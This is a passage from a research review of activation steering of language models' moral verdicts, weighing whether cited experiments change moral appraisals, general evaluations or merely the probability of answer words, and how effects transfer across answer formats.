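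The pattern was weaker when a model reasoned in writing before answering mathematics problems. A classifier trained on problems where the correct answer had less probability mass than the wrong ones still chose correctly 71 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent when trained on problems where the correct answer had more. If the classifier had learned only to track probability mass, the first figure should have been much lower, except on problems where nearly all the sampled answers were right.

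These tasks are only partly moral. BBQ questions mostly require the model to read a passage without falling back on a stereotype. SafetyBench has a category on ethics and morality, but it also covers areas like physical health and privacy, and the steering results combine all its categories. Both benchmarks have an answer key, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how serious the clerk's theft was.

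The choice of source questions offers a narrower explanation of the steering result than the hypothesis does. The correct answer was the more likely one in every source question, so the vector pointed towards likely answers by construction. Including questions where the wrong answer was more likely might have cancelled that component, just as balancing the letters cancels ℓ. The experiment shows that a vector labelled "correct" can be a vector for "likely", but not that every such vector is.

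Probability mass can also reflect an appraisal. A model that judges theft harshly will put most of its mass on "wrong" in every wording, so a vector that tracks mass could be tracking the strength of that judgment. At least one moral result also doesn't fit the prediction. In Shi's main results, the framing vector pushed answers towards "acceptable", although the unsteered model usually gave that side a low probability. A simple preference for the words "acceptable" and "yes" explains this better than mass does.

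### Features that detect content and features that promote words

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, study which sparse autoencoder features steer a model well. They distinguish *input features*, which respond to particular words in the prompt, from *output features*, which make the model write particular words. For each feature, they list the 20 words it promotes most when projected directly onto the vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much the listed words gain in rank and probability.

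A feature at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 for the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

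Few features scored highly on both measures. Input features dominated the first half of the network, and output features dominated the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. Discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of listed words in the steered text.

That success measure is partly circular because it counts the same words that define an output feature. A fairer test used a language model to grade whether the text expressed the concept, read fluently and followed the instructions. Filtering raised the combined score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to lower scores that the benchmark's creators published earlier. Features that promote words still steered better than features that only detect them. A vector that detects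 descriptions of theft might therefore have little effect on a verdict, and one that steers the verdict well might work because it promotes the word "wrong".

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B using only the weights. The share of output features, which promote a coherent group of words, rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last layer. Removing an output feature changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features that promote no coherent group. Output features should be rare at the fairly early layer where Shi steered, so the direct route probably matters less there than for a vector added near the end.

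### A moral vector at the point of answering

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered moral verdicts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a separate vector for each pair of prompts. The pairs they list change the act and leave the verdict blank, as in "Lying to save lives is morally..." and "Lying to save face is morally...", although their summary describes the contrast as one between "wrong" and "acceptable". They subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's, then added the scaled difference at the last token. In their main experiment, they did this in the feed-forward parts of ten layers, ranging from the first to the last. In a further experiment on single neurons, they used only layers 28 and 31 (the last).

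This design makes the answer-token reading plausible, even though neither verdict word appears in the prompts. As with Shi's verdict direction, the activations come from the point where the model is about to answer, so the difference between the two prompts' activations can include a preference for one verdict word. No layer follows layer 31, so what the researchers add to its output must affect the probabilities of the answer words directly.

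Another problem is that Liga and Yu chose each vector's direction using the same scores they later used to report its effect. They first tested each vector at low strength, and reversed it if it lowered the scores of permissive words such as "acceptable" relative to restrictive ones such as "wrong". At the best strength, 278 of the 284 prompts moved in the permissive direction, but most random vectors would probably do the same after this treatment. They did not test random vectors, but list this as a next step. Only 57 prompts (20.1 per cent) moved in the expected direction by more than 0.078, which changes the odds by about 8 per cent.

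In the neuron experiment, steering the five neurons with the largest contrast in each late layer "flipped" all 284 prompts, but Liga and Yu report that 253 of them already favoured the permissive words. A flip must therefore mean a shift past their threshold of only 0.039, not a change of verdict.

Their check for side effects can't separate the two readings either. Steering left all 852 outputs on neutral prompts unchanged, including completions of "The capital of France is". But a small boost to "acceptable" would not displace "Paris", so steering that only made certain answer words more likely would also pass this check. Liga and colleagues later found a direction that made moral words 6 to 39 percentage points more likely after "is a matter of", but had no effect specific to moral cases when the prompt asked for a judgment.

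### When a word rises because the appraisal changed

The best reply to the answer-token reading is that a changed appraisal must also raise the score of "wrong", because the model gives its verdict with that word. We would therefore expect the vector to promote the word on either reading. Even the direct effect of 1.2 could reflect an appraisal. Late layers may record how bad an act is along some direction, and training may have aligned the unembedding row for "wrong" with that direction. Adding v would then make the recorded appraisal harsher and the word more likely at once. The push would be the same for every scenario, as it would be if the model had become more severe about everything.

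Some effective vectors also show little sign of promoting particular words. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports on vectors trained at different depths to improve reasoning. Those in the lower and middle layers worked well, although projecting them directly onto the vocabulary showed no strong preference for particular words. Vectors in the highest layers did promote particular words but worked less well. Arad and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because their tests give higher scores to text that mentions a concept, while reasoning requires different words at each step.

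Wu and colleagues found that most middle-layer switches between tools still occurred after they removed the part of the vector that favours the tools' names, so a direct preference for those names can't explain these switches. The "get" tools still count against interpreting this as a change in the model's intention. On moral questions, Yu, Yi and colleagues used vectors built from short scenes to change numerical ratings, which a preference for the word "wrong" could not do by itself. But even if steering changed the appraisal behind the word, that appraisal might not be moral, since "wrong" also applies to an incorrect sum or a misspelt name.

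## The view that steering moves something more general than a moral judgment

A steering vector that acts on the meaning of a scenario, without favoring any answer word, may still not act on a moral judgment. Suppose a vector makes a model evaluate everything more negatively. The model would rate the clerk's cover-up of the missing £10 as worse, but it would also give lower ratings to the clerk's handwriting and choice of lunch. This vector would pass most tests designed to separate an appraisal from an answer word, because the model would rate the cover-up as worse in any answer format.

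Steering may have a *general evaluation effect*, meaning that it changes a good-or-bad evaluation that the model also uses in non-moral judgments. To detect this, researchers have to steer non-moral judgments too, and these should differ from the moral ones only in the standard involved. A vector can also be too general within ethics. For example, one named after Kantian ethics might make a model apply moral theories of every kind.

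### Judging a theft and judging a harvest

Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In one moral pair, someone either comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve a different norm, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), manners, taste or the use of evidence. Descriptive pairs don't concern anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the categories, and the researchers kept 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive ones. The raters scored how far each difference was a moral matter on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the moral pairs an average of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

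Fourteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters continued each phrase after "is morally" or just "is". A phrase's score was the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving words. The model's preference on a pair was the better phrase's score minus the worse phrase's.

The researchers built what they call the stance direction from half of their moral pairs and pairs about other norms, subtracting the average activation on the unacceptable phrases from the average on the acceptable ones. They tested it on the other half and on all the descriptive pairs. Adding the direction once, three quarters of the way through the layers, raised the scores of both phrases in a pair by 40 to 240 per cent of the model's preference between the two. At 100 per cent, mocking a crying child would score as well as comforting one did before. The effect appeared for all three kinds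 of pair in all 14 models. A direction built only from moral pairs also pointed much the same way as one built only from pairs about other norms, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94.

This result is consistent with steering changing the model's evaluations in general, but also with it changing only the answer words. The researchers added the direction at the last token, fairly late in the network, and measured its effect by the probability of words such as "good" and "acceptable". A vector that only made approving words more likely would also raise the scores of both phrases in every pair.

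The category direction is the average activation on moral phrases minus the average on phrases about other norms, with both sets including good and bad versions. It made moral words 6 to 39 points more likely after "is a matter of", even when the phrase was about a tent or a harvest. When the prompt ended in "is" and the model had to evaluate the phrase, the same direction lowered the scores of all three kinds of phrase, by 5 to 51 per cent of the preference. Liga and colleagues suggest that the direction mostly carries the negative tone of the moral phrases. A vector that contrasts moral with non-moral text could therefore make a model condemn a theft more strongly without making it more sensitive to morality, and it would also make the model judge a harvest more negatively.

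### A shared pathway and a small moral part

Liga and colleagues also found evidence for a shared evaluation without adding vectors. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse phrase, and recorded how far the score moved. (Attention heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part.) In each model, they had already picked out ten heads that seemed to specialise in moral prompts. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect whether or not the norm was moral. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

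When the researchers replaced the outputs of these ten heads with their averages, the typical model lost 23 per cent of its preference on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms. The heads also respond to phrases that don't involve norms. On phrases such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair", where nobody does anything right or wrong, the heads accounted for the same share of the preference as on the norm pairs, as long as the prompt didn't contain "morally".

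A further test addresses the worry about approving words, because neither its prompt nor its answer contained an evaluative word. The models saw both phrases as options A and B and had to choose one. Disabling the ten shared heads still removed 24 per cent of the preference on moral pairs, compared with 5 per cent for ten random heads. But disabling the shared heads had a larger effect than disabling any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models. In those six, the shared heads seem to contribute to an evaluation that isn't limited to words like "good", although in two of them disabling the heads also eliminated the model's ability to find a given word in one of the options.

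How specific to moral content a component appears depends heavily on the prompts used for comparison. The researchers first compared moral prompts with descriptive ones that ended in phrases like "is typically". In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral prompts, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. When the researchers instead used prompts about other norms, all ending in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03. Sparse autoencoder features were also sensitive to the wording of the comparison prompts. A set of 91 features that had seemed to detect moral content had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. The average on neutral prompts rose to 0.096 when those prompts ended in "morally".

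Some of what the models compute is specific to morality, but it has little influence on the verdict. Given a few examples, all 14 models could identify which standard a phrase involved, choosing the raters' answer from five options for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts. To test whether this information affects evaluation, Liga and colleagues estimated which words a middle layer steers the output towards, and used this to find a direction for moral words as opposed to words like "prudence" and "politeness". Removing that direction weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested, and weakened the other preferences less or not at all. They removed it at one layer and one position at a time, so copies of the information elsewhere may have made the effect look smaller than it is.

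Part of this remaining moral effect may come from subject matter. In four Llama models, disabling neurons that responded more to moral pairs cut the moral preference by 5 to 9 per cent and left other preferences almost unchanged. The researchers then tested pairs of situations that differ only in who might suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In Llama-3.2-1B, disabling the same neurons had about the same effect for both, with falls of 5.9 and 5.4 per cent. The neurons seem to respond more to car journeys and danger than to duties towards other people. The models' answers did sometimes reflect the distinction, rating the risk to others more severely in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt and more leniently in none.

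If a model's moral verdicts depend mainly on an evaluation shared with non-moral judgments, a vector built by contrasting acceptable with unacceptable acts will mostly change that shared evaluation. Researchers won't notice this if they test the vector only on moral scenarios, or check only that factual answers stay the same. The problem is less likely to affect the care and fairness vectors of Yu, Yi and colleagues, which were built by contrast with breaches of social norms.

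These experiments used short English phrases and one-sentence scenarios, and measured the next word or option letter. The chat models also received raw text without their usual conversation format. It is unknown whether models use the same pathway for a long dilemma in conversation.

### When moral worth leaks into grammar and price

Different kinds of good can also interfere with one another inside a model. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used 17 sentences describing acts from very good to very bad. Each had four versions with progressively more grammatical errors and another four that mentioned a background object of varying price. For example, a narrator who donates a kidney notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

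People's ratings of morality and grammar were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 across the 68 sentences about grammar, while Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Its price ratings were even more closely related to morality, with a correlation of 0.73 with how moral people found the act, compared with 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's actual price.

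The influence ran mostly from morality to the grammar and price ratings. Qwen's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (0.97) and hardly depended on grammar or price. Some commercial models, including GPT-5.4 nano, rated grammar accurately, but nano's price ratings still correlated with morality (0.46).

Cho and colleagues then intervened on the activations. They built a moral vector by subtracting the average activation on 48 bad acts from the average on 48 good ones, and used it to reverse the moral component of the residual stream at every token:

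x′ = x − 2(x·v)v

Here v is the moral vector scaled to length 1. If an activation x has a component of 3 along v, the component becomes −3 and everything else stays the same. Removing the component instead of reversing it, by dropping the factor of 2, had no reliable effect even on moral ratings, and the researchers don't know why.

Reversing the moral component in Qwen's middle layers reduced the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B showed similar patterns. Ratings of animal sizes and US state temperatures did not change, so the intervention hadn't simply disrupted the models.

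These results are hard to explain as an answer-token effect, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged. They also don't fit a single scale of goodness. If one direction carried both moral and grammatical goodness, reversing it should have ruined the grammar ratings, but they improved. This suggests that the model has a separate evaluation of grammar that moral content distorts. The answer to a question that only calls for a word like "good" or "bad", as in the experiments of Liga and colleagues, may depend on what the moral and grammatical evaluations share, while a rating of grammar on a defined scale depends more on the part specific to grammar.

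The price results need more caution. People rated the sentences for morality and grammar, but for economic value the researchers used retail prices as the correct answer. A model asked for the economic value of a sentence that mentions a kidney donation and a watch might reasonably consider the donation as well as the watch. In Qwen, positions along the moral and economic vectors also had a correlation of 0.37 at an early layer but −0.80 at layer 17, so the same vector might raise or lower price ratings depending on where researchers add it.

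*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) provides another argument against a single good-or-bad scale. For each of five ethical frameworks, Xu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of six models, then tested them on the other frameworks' questions. If the models used a single scale, all the classifiers should transfer about equally well. Instead, classifiers trained on duties partly worked for virtues, while those trained on common-sense morality did little better than chance on justice. However, Xu and colleagues later found that the classifiers relied partly on the wording of the question templates, which differs between frameworks and could partly explain the uneven transfer.

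### Comparing a vector with its competitor

Xu and Sun look within ethics for the second kind of excess generality. A vector for Kantian ethics should make a model check whether an act follows a rule that everyone could follow, or whether it treats someone merely as a means. A vector for utilitarianism should make it identify which act produces the most welfare. If the vectors represent the theories they are named after, swapping one for the other should change the reasons a model gives.

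The researchers built vectors from 64 published dilemmas. They recorded the model's activation at the last prompt token, at layer 20 of 32, under two instructions. One was a neutral instruction to give a decision and explain it, and the other named and defined one framework. Each vector captures the difference between the activations under the two instructions, which the researchers extracted in three ways, including the plain average. They then added the vector at the end of the prompt and at every generated token while the model answered new dilemmas in free text.

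A second language model scored every answer for both frameworks. For each framework, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the standard the answer used, how well the answer applied it to the situation, and how well it supported the conclusion. Naming a framework without applying it earned no points for application. Dividing the total by six gave a score from 0 to 1.

The specificity of a vector is the difference it makes to its own framework's score compared with the competing vector. If Y_K(v_U) is the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and so on, then

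specificity for Kant = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

specificity for utilitarianism = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

Xu and Sun report the average of the two. Averaging matters when one vector is merely stronger than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.10 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.04. The Kantian vector then seems to have a specificity of 0.06, but the utilitarian vector has −0.06, so the average is correctly zero. A comparison with random vectors would not reveal the problem, since random vectors don't carry a general request for ethical reasoning.

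They set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a rubric point. A vector counts as falling short only if the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is below this margin. That is a stronger result than failing to find a difference, which could just mean the experiment was too small.

In the main experiment, all 18 combinations of model, extraction method and strength fell short, and the highest upper bound was 0.05. Instructions in the prompt separated the frameworks by 0.74 to 0.98 on the same measure. In a dilemma where a teacher suspects a student of cheating, OLMo-3-7B's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both frameworks, and neither vector changed either score. Telling the model to reason as a Kantian gave 1.00 for Kant and 0.00 for utilitarianism. At the higher strength, the two vectors produced the same answer word for word 5 to 31 per cent of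 the time, depending on the model.

The reason is that the two vectors are nearly the same. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a distinguishing part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of c, the part that distinguishes them accounts for (1 − c)/2 of the squared length of each. The cosines between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors averaged 0.85 to 0.90, so the distinguishing part accounts for only 5 to 8 per cent. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one. It also had a cosine of about 0.7 with the shared part of two vectors for an economic and a legal perspective, so much of it may not concern ethics.

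### A pair of vectors that passes

Xu and Sun repeated the procedure with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, because a test that no vector could pass would be little use for studying ethics. The two tone vectors had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5, so by the same formula at least a quarter of each was distinctive. The table shows specificity. It gives the strength of the larger doses relative to the vector's natural length, which is the length of the average difference it was derived from.

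| Model | Prompting for a framework | Framework vectors, main experiment | Framework vectors, twice natural length | Tone vectors, twice natural length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The tone vectors passed in all three models. The third column of numbers is the fairer comparison because the main experiment used much weaker steering, at most half the natural length. In that column, the gap between tone and ethics is smaller, especially in OLMo. But OLMo's result came with a loss of quality, and both of its framework vectors moved the answers in the same direction, lowering the utilitarian score, though the Kantian vector lowered it more.

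Tone may be easier to steer than moral reasoning, because a single vector can make every sentence more cheerful, whereas applying a moral theory takes different words at each step. Xu and Sun also replaced the last prompt token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that asked for a framework. This reproduced at most 2% of the effect of prompting. The model apparently has to keep attending to the instruction where it appears in the prompt, and a vector added at later positions can't reproduce that. The vectors therefore fail partly because this kind of steering is limited and partly because they overlap.

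The study covers three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used all 32 test dilemmas only for the main configuration and eight for the other comparisons. A language model scored the answers. A second one led to the same conclusions, but the two models' Kantian scores agreed only weakly (correlations of 0.22 to 0.34). Most important for moral steering, the scores measure the reasoning in an answer rather than its verdict. In the cheating example, the teacher followed the school's policy under every instruction and vector. The study also built its vectors by contrasting two instructions rather than two sets of scenes, so the results don't show that a vector built from scenes of cruelty has the same fault. No one has tested Shi's framing direction, or most other moral vectors, against a matched competitor.

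### A claim of precise control between two theories

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report much better control over the same two kinds of reasoning, utilitarian and duty-based (deontological). They aim to set the balance between the two to any chosen ratio, such as 70 to 30.

Their method first finds attention heads whose outputs predict the correct answers to both utilitarian and deontological questions. In each layer it then finds feed-forward units associated with only one of the theories. To favour utilitarianism, it blocks the signal from the shared heads to the deontological units. The researchers record activations while blocking each side in turn, and extract one direction for each theory, u and d, chosen to stand out from what the two have in common. As the model writes, they make the smallest change to the activation h that satisfies

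k(d − u)·h = log(α_D/α_U)

where α_U and α_D are the desired weights and k is a scaling constant. For a 70 to 30 balance in favour of utilitarianism, the right-hand side is log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85.

On 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the measured balance between the utilitarian and deontological sides in Llama-2-7B-Chat was within five percentage points of the target at all 11 settings. Without the added directions, blocking the deontological side raised the model's utilitarian share from 62 per cent to 84, and blocking the utilitarian side lowered it to 20. Blocking was less dependable in Vicuna-7B, another chat model, where blocking the deontological side lowered the utilitarian share from 81 per cent to 61 instead of raising it.

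These figures measure which theory the model names. The researchers compare the probability of the first token of "utilitarianism" with that of "deontology" after the words "From a". Their other main measure is which of the two names appears in the answer. The method also selects feed-forward units by how closely they align with the unembedding entry for the theory's name, so it partly targets the words the researchers later measure. A model could begin "From a utilitarian perspective" and then give the reasons it would have given anyway. Yuan and colleagues report a human evaluation that supports their method, but the precise calibration is based on the names.

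Xu and Sun tested a simpler direction of this kind, the difference between average activations under the two framework instructions. The subtraction removes the request that both instructions share, so it should avoid the main fault of their earlier vectors. At its natural length, the direction had about a tenth of prompting's effect on the reasoning scores, no more than a random direction as long as the framework vectors. Stronger steering along directions of this kind reached between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's effect before the answers lost too much quality, while random directions of similar length reached at most an eighth. Steering therefore still gives some control over the choice of theory when answers get no credit for merely naming one, but far less than the calibration figures suggest.

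Xu and Sun used newer models than Yuan and colleagues and did not rerun their full method, which also blocks connections and edits several layers. They describe an earlier study of eleven models and six moral systems, in which directions built by contrasting one framework with another could still substitute for each other. The effects of these directions passed through a small shared set of directions related to approval and disapproval, so even subtracting a competing theory may leave a general evaluation behind.

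## Whether the effect survives a change of answer wording and format

If steering changes how a model appraises a scenario, the change should appear whatever wording or format the model uses to answer. Researchers can test this by building a steering vector in one answer format and adding it while the model answers in others. They have to keep the layer, strength and token positions fixed, because retuning them for each format may turn up a setting that works by chance.

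The formats should share no answer words. A vector built from yes/no answers about the clerk and the missing £10 could be tried on lettered options, on a rating from 0 to 10 and on a short judgment in the model's own words. Huang's questions, written for unsteered models, would suit this test. The rating questions come in 48 versions, combining four numerical scales, three wordings (acceptable, right, should), two scale directions and two things to rate (the action or its alternative). Another 12 versions ask for free text. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) describes a similar design for vectors that represent personal values, with free-form questionnaire answers, dilemmas that set values against each other, and real user queries.

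Rewording only the question is a weaker test. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that make a model perform a small language task, such as giving a word's opposite. On Llama-3.1-8B, the antonym vectors scored 74 per cent both on the question template they came from and on other templates. But the opposite of "hot" is "cold" in every template, so the model never had to express the same result in different words.

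### What transfer would and would not show

If a vector built from yes/no answers also changes ratings and choices between letters, it can't only be making "no" more likely. It could still be making related words more likely, because "wrong", "bad", "unacceptable" and "no" often appear in similar contexts. Such a vector would make free-text judgments sound harsher, and it might lower a rating if the prompt describes 0 as "totally unacceptable". It would be less likely to change choices between letters, provided each letter stands for "wrong" in half the trials. A general evaluation of the kind Liga and colleagues found would transfer to every format.

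Liga and colleagues ran a comparable test, but disabled parts of the model instead of steering it. Disabling their ten shared attention heads weakened the typical model's moral preference about as much when it chose between letters as when it answered in words such as "good". With letters, disabling the heads also weakened preferences about other norms, by 21 per cent. In some models, then, the heads affect more than one set of answer words.

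Researchers often check for a bias towards "yes" by asking a steered model unrelated questions. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), steering rarely produced a "yes" to questions whose answer was clearly no. The highest rates were 22.7 per cent for Qwen, on whether it had a special interest in fruits, and 11.2 per cent for Llama, on whether snakes have eyelids. Absurd questions closer to the subject of the experiment got a "yes" far more often. A moral study would therefore need control questions about the scenario, such as whether the clerk stole a million pounds.

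If a vector fails to transfer to a new format, that format may just be hard to steer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in Gemma-3 12B, the size of a vector's effect depended mainly on where researchers applied it and much less on where they had trained it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that transfer between tasks depends on how naturally the trait fits the new task.

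The remedy is to build a second vector in the new format and compare the two. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) calls this comparison recovery:

recovery = effect of the transferred vector / effect of a vector built in the new format

If a yes/no vector raises the clerk's wrongness rating by 0.3 points and a vector built from ratings raises it by 0.4, recovery is 0.75. The small shift then reflects the rating format more than the vector. Free-text answers have no single answer token, so researchers also have to decide where to record the activations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers three places: just before the answer begins, at its last token, and averaged over the whole answer.

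### Putting different formats on one scale

A logit gap and a ten-point rating have different units. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector provide a common one:

standardised shift = (shift from the vector − mean shift from random vectors) / standard deviation of the random shifts

Researchers can also use a prompt for comparison. They tell the unsteered model to judge strictly, measure how far each answer moves, and express the steering effect as a share of that movement. The table uses invented numbers for the clerk example.

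| | Yes/no logit gap | Rating from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from the vector | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean shift from random vectors | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation of random shifts | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Standardised shift | 4 | 2 |
| Shift from the strict prompt | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Share of the prompted shift | 50% | 20% |

Both shifts are larger than random vectors usually produce, so the vector's effect transfers. But the vector produces a much smaller share of the possible change in the rating than in the yes/no answer, which suggests that part of its effect is specific to yes/no answers.

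*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a related index based on five random vectors. The average effect was 4.9 in the original answer format, 5.5 for direct answers and 4.7 for opaque answer codes. It was 0.0 when the labels were reversed, so similar effects in three formats don't guarantee that a vector follows the meaning of the answer.

Another common measure divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across items. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) applies it to both prompting and steering, which puts the two on the same scale. For moral verdicts, however, a vector that pushes every answer by the same amount gets a high score because its changes vary little. A vector that changes the appraisal should affect theft more than harmless acts, and this variation would lower its score.

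Steering also has to be compared with prompting on the same behaviour, because the gap between them varies. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering towards personality traits scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting Llama, but steering towards the manner of public figures scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) sets up this comparison for morality, measuring prompted personas and steering vectors against the same baseline.

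### A moral vector in three formats

Sauter and Schirmer give the most detailed account of how the answer format affects a moral vector. They started with dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They added context that favours breaking the rule: the deaths it would prevent, the hostages' screams, or the fact that the hostages are "your family". Across their 22 models, most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards the rule-breaking action.

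For the steering experiments they used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They subtracted the activation at the last prompt token without the context from the activation with it, and took a weighted average over 106 dilemmas:

v = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here uᵢ is the difference for dilemma i, and wᵢ is how much adding the context raised the probability of the rule-breaking action (zero if the probability fell). A dilemma where the probability rose from 0.2 to 0.6 counts four times as much as one where it rose from 0.2 to 0.3. The vector therefore represents sensitivity to a kind of context rather than the judgment that something is wrong.

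The model answered in three formats. It gave the letter of an action in *A/B*, another one-token answer in *Compare*, and the full text of its preferred action in *Repeat*. Sauter and Schirmer built their final vectors from A/B prompts alone and tested them on 32 new dilemmas. Their fitted slopes imply that adding a vector at the maximum strength of 5 to a dilemma without the extra context made rule-breaking 10 to 14 points more likely. The context itself added about 9 points when it concerned consequences, 2 when it was emotional and 6 when it concerned relationships. At full strength, steering also had a larger effect than a system prompt telling the model to give weight to the context.

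These results are averages over the three formats, so they don't show that the effect transfers from one format to another. An average effect of 12 points could come from 12 points in each format, or from 36 in A/B and none in the other two.

The final test averaged over both orders of the actions, which largely cancels any simple preference for one letter. The vectors could have such a preference because the rule-breaking action comes second in 535 of the 544 usable source dilemmas. Unless the researchers swapped the order when they built the vectors, "B" nearly always meant breaking the rule, and the vectors would have encoded a preference for "B". A preference for acting over refusing is harder to rule out. The alternative to "I kill the leader" is "I refuse to kill the leader", so a vector that made refusal less likely could produce the same shift in all three formats.

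### What the similarities between formats imply

Sauter and Schirmer also measured how similar the individual differences uᵢ were. The table gives average cosine similarities. The first three columns of numbers compare different dilemmas in one format, and the last three compare the same dilemma in two formats.

| Context | A/B | Compare | Repeat | A/B with Compare | A/B with Repeat | Compare with Repeat |
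|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Relationships | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The similarities across formats are higher, but this could be because the same words were added to the dilemma in both. It matters more which formats match. If the differences mainly reflected the answer token the model was about to produce, the two one-token formats should have been the most alike. Instead, A/B was closest to Repeat, in which the model writes out a whole action. This surprised Sauter and Schirmer, and it is evidence against a pure answer-token effect. (The figures come from layers 13 to 15, while the main text puts the steering at layers 14 to 22, so they may not describe exactly the vectors used.)

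The A/B vector also steered better than vectors from the other formats or from several formats combined. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that A/B gives a more consistent signal, and that adding noisier formats dilutes it. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that vectors work better when the activation differences used to build them point in similar directions. For relationships, though, A/B was barely more consistent than the Compare format.

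A more mundane explanation is that the vectors differed in length. The average of many vectors is longer when they point the same way, and Sauter and Schirmer multiplied this average by α without describing any step to equalise lengths. If the individual differences were equally long in every format and had equal weights, the A/B vector for consequences would be about 14 per cent longer than the Compare vector, and so would steer harder at the same α. The A/B vector may also have had an advantage if the vectors were compared on A/B questions. The paper mentions testing in all formats only for the final evaluation, after the best vector had been chosen. The A/B vector's success could therefore mean that the A/B format captures the response to context most cleanly, or that the vector is especially good at changing A/B answers.

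Adding the vector at every token worked much better than adding it only at the last prompt token. Sauter and Schirmer take this to mean that the context changes how the model represents the whole scenario, not just a decision at the end. This fits the view that steering changes the model's moral appraisal, since only steering at earlier tokens can change how the model processes the description of the hostages.

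But steering at every token also applies the vector many more times, and the researchers used the same range of α for both methods. Models tolerate far stronger steering at the last prompt token alone, so a fair comparison would have tried much higher strengths there. Steering at every token also continues while the model writes, so in the Repeat format it can favour particular words throughout the answer.

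The vectors had some effect on ETHICS, a benchmark with a different kind of moral question. Subtracting the emotional vector at full strength lowered accuracy on everyday moral judgments from 71 to 59 per cent, but accuracy doesn't show whether the model became harsher or more lenient. At every strength, accuracy stayed at 49.7 per cent on the questions about duty and 50.1 per cent on those about justice, as it would if the model gave the same answer every time, so those questions couldn't be used to detect a change in appraisal.

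### From multiple choice to free text

The best evidence on free text comes from behaviours other than moral appraisal. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built steering vectors for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using pairs of opposed answers to two-choice questions. Raj fixed the layer and strength using two-choice data, then asked the models for free-text answers to 24 prompts per behaviour. Another language model, which was not told which answers were steered, scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

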